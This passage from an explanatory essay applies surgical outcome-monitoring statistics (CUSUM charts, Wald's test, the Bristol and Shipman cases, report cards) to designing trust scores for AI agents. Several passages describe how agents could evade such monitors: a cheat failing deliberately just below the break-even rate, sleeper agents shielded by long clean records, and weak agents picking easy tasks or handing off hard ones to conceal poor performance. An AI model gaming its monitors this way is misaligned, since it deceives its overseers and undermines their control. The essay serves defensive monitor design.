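The last two rows have the same failure weight because p₁ is five times p₀ in both. But when failures are rare, even a bad agent nearly always succeeds, so one more success is weak evidence that an agent is good. The success weight therefore shrinks in proportion to the failure rates, and the ratio of failure weight to success weight grows. An operator whose incidents become ten times rarer needs a ratio about ten times as large.

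No scheme with the same average time to a false alarm detects the change to p₁ sooner, on average, than one using these weights. George Moustakides proved this in 1986, as Steiner, Cook and colleagues explain in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000).

### What a five-to-one rule can tell apart

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the failure rates that a given ratio suits. Five to one, the ratio in Microsoft's Rust code and several other published rules, is right for distinguishing agents that fail on 10% of actions from agents that fail on 25%. If good agents fail on 5%, it suits bad agents that fail on 36%. If good agents fail on 1%, it suits bad agents that fail on 56% (computed), and there is little need for a trust score to detect agents that bad.

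The shop's nine-to-one rule does better. It is close to the ideal ratio for separating a 5% agent from a 15% one.

A ratio that is too low also lets a patient cheat fail deliberately more often while staying below the break-even rate. Suppose the cheat makes honest mistakes on 1% of its actions. Under the 39-to-1 rule, it can add about 15 deliberate failures per 1,000 actions before its penalty starts to climb on average. Under a five-to-one rule, it can add about 157.

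The right ratio doesn't close the gap completely, because an agent that never errs by accident could still cheat on every fortieth action. The operator could narrow the gap by moving p₁ closer to p₀. With rates of 1% and 2%, the ratio is 68 and the break-even rate is 1.4%. But evidence against an agent failing at the unacceptable rate then builds up only about a tenth as fast as it does with rates of 1% and 5%.

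When the break-even rate is low, harder work soon pushes honest agents past it. Under the 39-to-1 rule, a rise in their failure rate from 1% to 3% would be enough.

### Why the chart stops at zero

Some hospitals plot a simpler running total of expected minus actual deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that a surgeon on such a chart "can build up credit". After a long run of good results, the total is so far from the limit that a real decline takes a long time to show. A long clean record protected DynaTrust's sleeper agents in the same way.

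Steiner and Woodall compared the two charts in simulations. In one, 10% of patients were expected to die, and patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, while the simpler chart was over its limit in only 32% of runs. Each death added about 0.6 to the CUSUM and the limit was 3.4, so six deaths in a row pushed it over the limit even from zero, however good the first 93 results had been.

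A ceiling on a trust score works like the floor on the penalty, and its effect depends on how far it is from the gate. In Microsoft's Rust code, an agent at the ceiling falls below the gate after 11 failures in a row, while a chart with weights of 1.61 and 0.041 and a limit of 4.5 would signal after three.

### False alarms against slow detection

After fixing the weights, the designer chooses the limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this choice in terms of the average number of observations before a false alarm and the average number before the chart detects a real decline.

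The next table gives both for rates of 1% and 5%, with the weights rounded to 39 points for a failure and 1 point for a success. All figures are for an agent that starts with no penalty.

| Limit | Fewest failures that can reach it | Average actions to a false alarm (agent fails on 1%) | Average actions to detection (agent fails on 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 2 | 410 | 43 |
| 79 points | 3 | 1,850 | 73 |
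| 118 points | 4 | 9,000 | 109 |
| 157 points | 5 | 45,000 | 148 |

Each step down the table makes false alarms about five times rarer and delays detection by only 30 to 40 actions. The bad agent's penalty rises by about a point per action, so it takes at most 39 more actions to gain 39 more points. The good agent's penalty tends to fall, so it reaches a high limit only through an unlucky run of failures, and each extra failure required makes such a run much less likely.

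The wrong ratio makes this trade-off far worse. A five-to-one chart with a limit of 11 points raises a false alarm about every 69,000 actions, which is a little better than the last row. But it takes 650 actions to catch the agent that fails on 5% of actions, because that failure rate is well below break-even and the penalty reaches the limit only when several failures occur close together.

The shop's rule suspends an agent with a 15% failure rate after roughly 90 refunds, and wrongly suspends one with a 5% rate about once in 24,000 refunds.

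The number of false alarms grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 honest agents each perform 100 actions a day, even the limit of 157 points produces about two false alarms a day. England's hospital regulator had this problem with a system that tracked at least 10,000 death rates. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who helped design it, told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into events at a hospital's neonatal unit, that the system could flag only the most extreme results. A less strict threshold would have overwhelmed the people who had to follow up the signals.

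### Weights that depend on the patient

So far every action has had the same chance of failure. Surgical patients differ in their risk of dying, so Steiner and colleagues extended the chart to allow for this. They used data on 6,994 heart operations performed at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of these patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. Using the first two years of data, they estimated each patient's risk before surgery from a standard score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and similar facts. The estimates ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest.

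Their chart looks for a doubling of the odds of death. If p is a patient's estimated risk, the weights become:

- a death adds ln(2 / (1 + p))
- a survival subtracts ln(1 + p)

For the healthiest patients, a death added 0.67 and a survival subtracted 0.024, a ratio of about 28. For patients with a score of 50, whose risk was just over one half, a death added 0.26 and a survival subtracted 0.43. The asymmetry reverses for any patient whose risk is above about 41% (computed), because such a patient's survival is stronger evidence of skill than their death is of poor surgery.

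They set the limit at 4.5, which gave a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 patients on average. A chart based on observed minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm rate, would take 485. Even with the first chart, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 patients would die before the signal, where 14 deaths would have been normal.

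Without the adjustment, the chart gave two wrong signals. Just before the end of 1994, it signalled that one experienced surgeon was worse than their colleagues, and by March 1995 it had signalled that the trainee surgeons, whose death rate was 2.5%, were better than theirs. Both signals disappeared after adjustment. The trainees had been getting easier patients, and if an operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record.

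AI agents create the same distortion when they hand difficult cases to a person or a stronger model, because any failure then counts against whoever took over the case instead of the agent that handed it over. An operator can correct for this by recording who started each case and how hard it looked at that point.

### Bristol and Harold Shipman

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to old records. One set came from the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies had died after heart surgery. Another covered older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 people before his arrest in 1998.

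The sequential probability ratio test adds up the same kind of weights without a floor, and its limit depends on the error rate, α, that the designer will tolerate. The course notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* give the rule, which Abraham Wald proved in 1945. If an agent is good, the chance that its record ever becomes more than 1/α times as probable for a bad agent as for a good one is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is ln(100), or about 4.6.

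*Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024) shows the result for Shipman, with limits for error rates of one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985, after about 40 murders, even using only deaths among his female patients.

The strict limits matter because there were about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. With an error rate of 1%, up to 270 innocent doctors could eventually trigger an alarm, while with a rate of one in a million probably none would. But in a test for doubled mortality, each death adds at most 0.69 to the score, so moving from the loosest limit to the strictest means waiting for at least 13 more deaths (computed).

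Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the Bristol hospital stood well apart from the 11 other centres in the comparison, and that a good monitoring system would have given a warning much earlier.

Both tests looked back at cases where everyone already knew the answer, so they couldn't show how many innocent people the method would accuse. The Shipman inquiry therefore commissioned a trial on other doctors. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reports that 33 of the 1,009 family doctors in the trial crossed one alarm threshold. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) shows a version of the chart on which 12 crossed, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

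According to Spiegelhalter's evidence, all 11 crossed the threshold before Shipman did, and the investigation found that they were good doctors who worked with hospices and retirement communities. If the health service had suspended doctors automatically, it would have suspended 11 innocent ones before him. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend the chart only for screening, with a careful investigation after each signal. An agent's operator could likewise check what work the agent had been given before taking away its permissions.

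### Evidence in the update, cost in the gate

The weights don't depend on how much harm a failure does, because Bayesian decision theory separates judging whether an agent is bad from deciding what to do about it. When a very sick patient dies, the chart adds only 0.26, even though death is the worst possible outcome.

Start with the odds that an agent is bad before it has done any work. Adding up the weights of its successes and failures, without a floor, gives the logarithm of how far the record shifts those odds. Now let C be the cost of suspending a good agent, and D the harm from leaving a bad one in place. Suspension has the lower expected cost once the odds that the agent is bad exceed C / D, which means once the sum of the weights exceeds

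ln(C / D) − ln(prior odds)

Suppose one agent in 100 is bad, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If wrongly suspending an agent costs the shop $500 and keeping a bad one costs $1,000, the gate is at 3.9. If good agents fail 1% of the time and bad ones 5%, it takes three failures close together to reach the gate. If the agent handles larger refunds, so keeping a bad one would cost $20,000, the gate drops to 0.9 and a single failure is enough, even though the shop's beliefs about the agent haven't changed.

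This simple version assumes that an agent is permanently good or bad, and that the shop gains nothing by waiting for more evidence. If a good agent can turn bad at any time, old successes lose their value, which is why the chart has a floor.

Putting the cost into the update instead would punish agents for the work they are given. Two agents might both fail on 1% of refunds, one handling $20 refunds and the other $2,000 refunds. If the shop counts each failure by the second agent ten times as heavily, that agent's asymmetry ratio rises from 39 to 390 and its break-even rate falls to about 0.26%. Its 1% failure rate is now above break-even, so it will drift to suspension even though it fails no more often than the first agent.

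The first of two good replies is that severe mistakes may be better evidence that an agent is bad. Suppose good agents make minor mistakes on 0.9% of actions and severe ones on 0.1%, while bad agents make them on 3% and 2%. A bad agent is then 3.3 times as likely as a good one to make a minor mistake, and 20 times as likely to make a severe one. The weights are 1.2 and 3.0, so a severe mistake should count two and a half times as much. But if one mistake in ten were severe for both kinds of agent, the two weights would be equal, however much damage the severe mistakes did.

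Two student projects at the National University of Singapore apply this idea to surgery. Sim (2020), in *Risk-Adjusted Sequential Probability Ratio Test Control Charting Procedures*, argues that a chart shouldn't count a patient who survives but stays bedridden the same as one who recovers fully. Fu (2017), in *Some Issues Using Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum Control Charting Procedures*, discusses a CUSUM with several grades of outcome, meant to give more accurate conclusions. Grades also help when the worst failures are rare, because milder failures provide evidence sooner.

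The other reply is that a penalty may be meant to deter. The members of Green and Porter's cartel learned nothing from their price wars, but started them because cheating would otherwise have been profitable. Deterrence is a sound reason for a heavy penalty, but the shop can apply that penalty after the agent crosses the gate, through a longer suspension or a lost deposit. The penalty then doesn't distort the score as an estimate, and the shop can change the deterrent without reinterpreting every agent's record.

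### Choosing easy patients

Surgeons can't easily hide deaths, but they can lower their death rates by avoiding patients who are likely to die. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to study the effects of these report cards.

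They measured how sick patients had been before treatment by their hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients didn't. Hospitals have little choice about which heart attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency, so the change among bypass patients came from which patients got surgery.

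More heart attack patients had bypass operations after the report cards, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, with a significant increase under only one of two assumptions about when the report cards took effect.

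In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys found little effect on decisions. Several studies of New York found large improvements in the quality of care. Dranove and colleagues reply that those studies counted only patients who had surgery, so the death rate could fall simply because surgeons were turning the sickest away. They found one benefit, that sicker patients were more likely to end up at teaching hospitals, but they judge the overall effect harmful, at least in the short run.

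Adjusting for difficulty may not stop surgeons from avoiding sick patients. The published death rates were already risk-adjusted, and Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons might still avoid these patients. First, a surgeon can see things about a patient that the database doesn't record. Second, the adjustment is imprecise, so a surgeon who fears a disastrous rating may not want to risk treating the sickest patients. Third, weak surgeons may do nearly as well as good ones on easy patients, so treating easy patients helps them conceal their lack of skill.

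The third reason would hold even if the adjustment were perfect. The table applies Steiner and colleagues' weights to tasks of different difficulty and shows how fast the penalty grows for a weak agent, defined as one with twice the normal odds of failure (computed).

| Normal failure rate on the task | Failure adds | Success subtracts | Asymmetry ratio | Weak agent's average gain in penalty per task |
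|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.010 | 69 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.095 | 6.3 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.057 |

Evidence against a weak agent accumulates 15 times more slowly if it sticks to the easiest tasks than if it takes the hardest. A good agent has the opposite incentive, because a hard task lowers its expected penalty more than an easy one does. So an operator should ask why an agent keeps turning down hard tasks.

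The more reliable remedy is for the shop to assign refunds at random, so that agents can't select the easy ones. Where agents must be free to decline, the shop can copy Dranove and colleagues' method by tracking every request that reaches an agent, including those it refuses or passes on. Someone other than the agent should also rate each request's difficulty before the work starts. Steiner and colleagues warn that some risk factors are subjective, so a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted.

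### Rates that nobody knows exactly

The formula's ratio is only as accurate as the values of p₀ and p₁. The operator partly chooses p₁ but has to estimate p₀. If trusted agents fail 10 times in 1,000 actions, their true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. An error of that size matters because, with the limit at 79 points, an honest agent that really fails on 2% of its actions triggers a false alarm about every 360 actions instead of every 1,850.

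An estimate that is too high also causes trouble, because the chart reacts slowly to a real decline in performance. Steiner and colleagues run a second chart to detect a halving of the odds of death. If it signals, the hospital should re-estimate the normal rate.

A bad agent takes longer to detect when failures are rare. For rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, a chart that requires at least three failures takes about 735 actions to catch the bad agent, ten times as many as for 1% and 5% (computed). In both cases the agent fails between three and four times on average before the chart signals. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong refund, but not if each is a leaked customer database. For failures that serious, the operator has to rely on preventing the action or counting near misses.

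Small changes are also hard to detect in short records. Steiner and Woodall simulated a death rate of 2% where 1% was expected. At patient 200, only 32% of the CUSUM charts and 21% of the simpler charts were over their limits.

Even the count of failures can be uncertain. The Bristol inquiry had seven data sets on deaths after children's heart surgery, and Spiegelhalter said that none of them agreed. The hospital's results were so far from the others' that the disagreement didn't change the conclusion, but a similar disagreement could easily change the verdict on an agent near the limit.

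Finally, adding the weights assumes that failures are independent once the agent's failure rate is known. If good agents fail 1% of the time and bad ones 5%, two independent failures multiply the odds that an agent is bad by 25. If one broken tool caused both, the second adds almost nothing and the true factor is closer to five. Route flap damping had this problem when it counted a single failure four times. Monitoring family doctors posed a related problem, because their patients' death rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for age, mostly for reasons the data didn't record. Aylin and colleagues widened the chart's allowance for chance to cover these differences, which is cautious but makes a real decline in performance harder to detect.

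Some clusters of failures are caused by the surgeon. Spiegelhalter described a children's heart surgeon, Marc de Leval, who lost a series of patients during one type of operation. De Leval retrained, changed his methods and then did 100 operations without a death. Afterwards, he and Spiegelhalter wrote an early paper on how surgeons could use factory charts to notice a run of deaths sooner.
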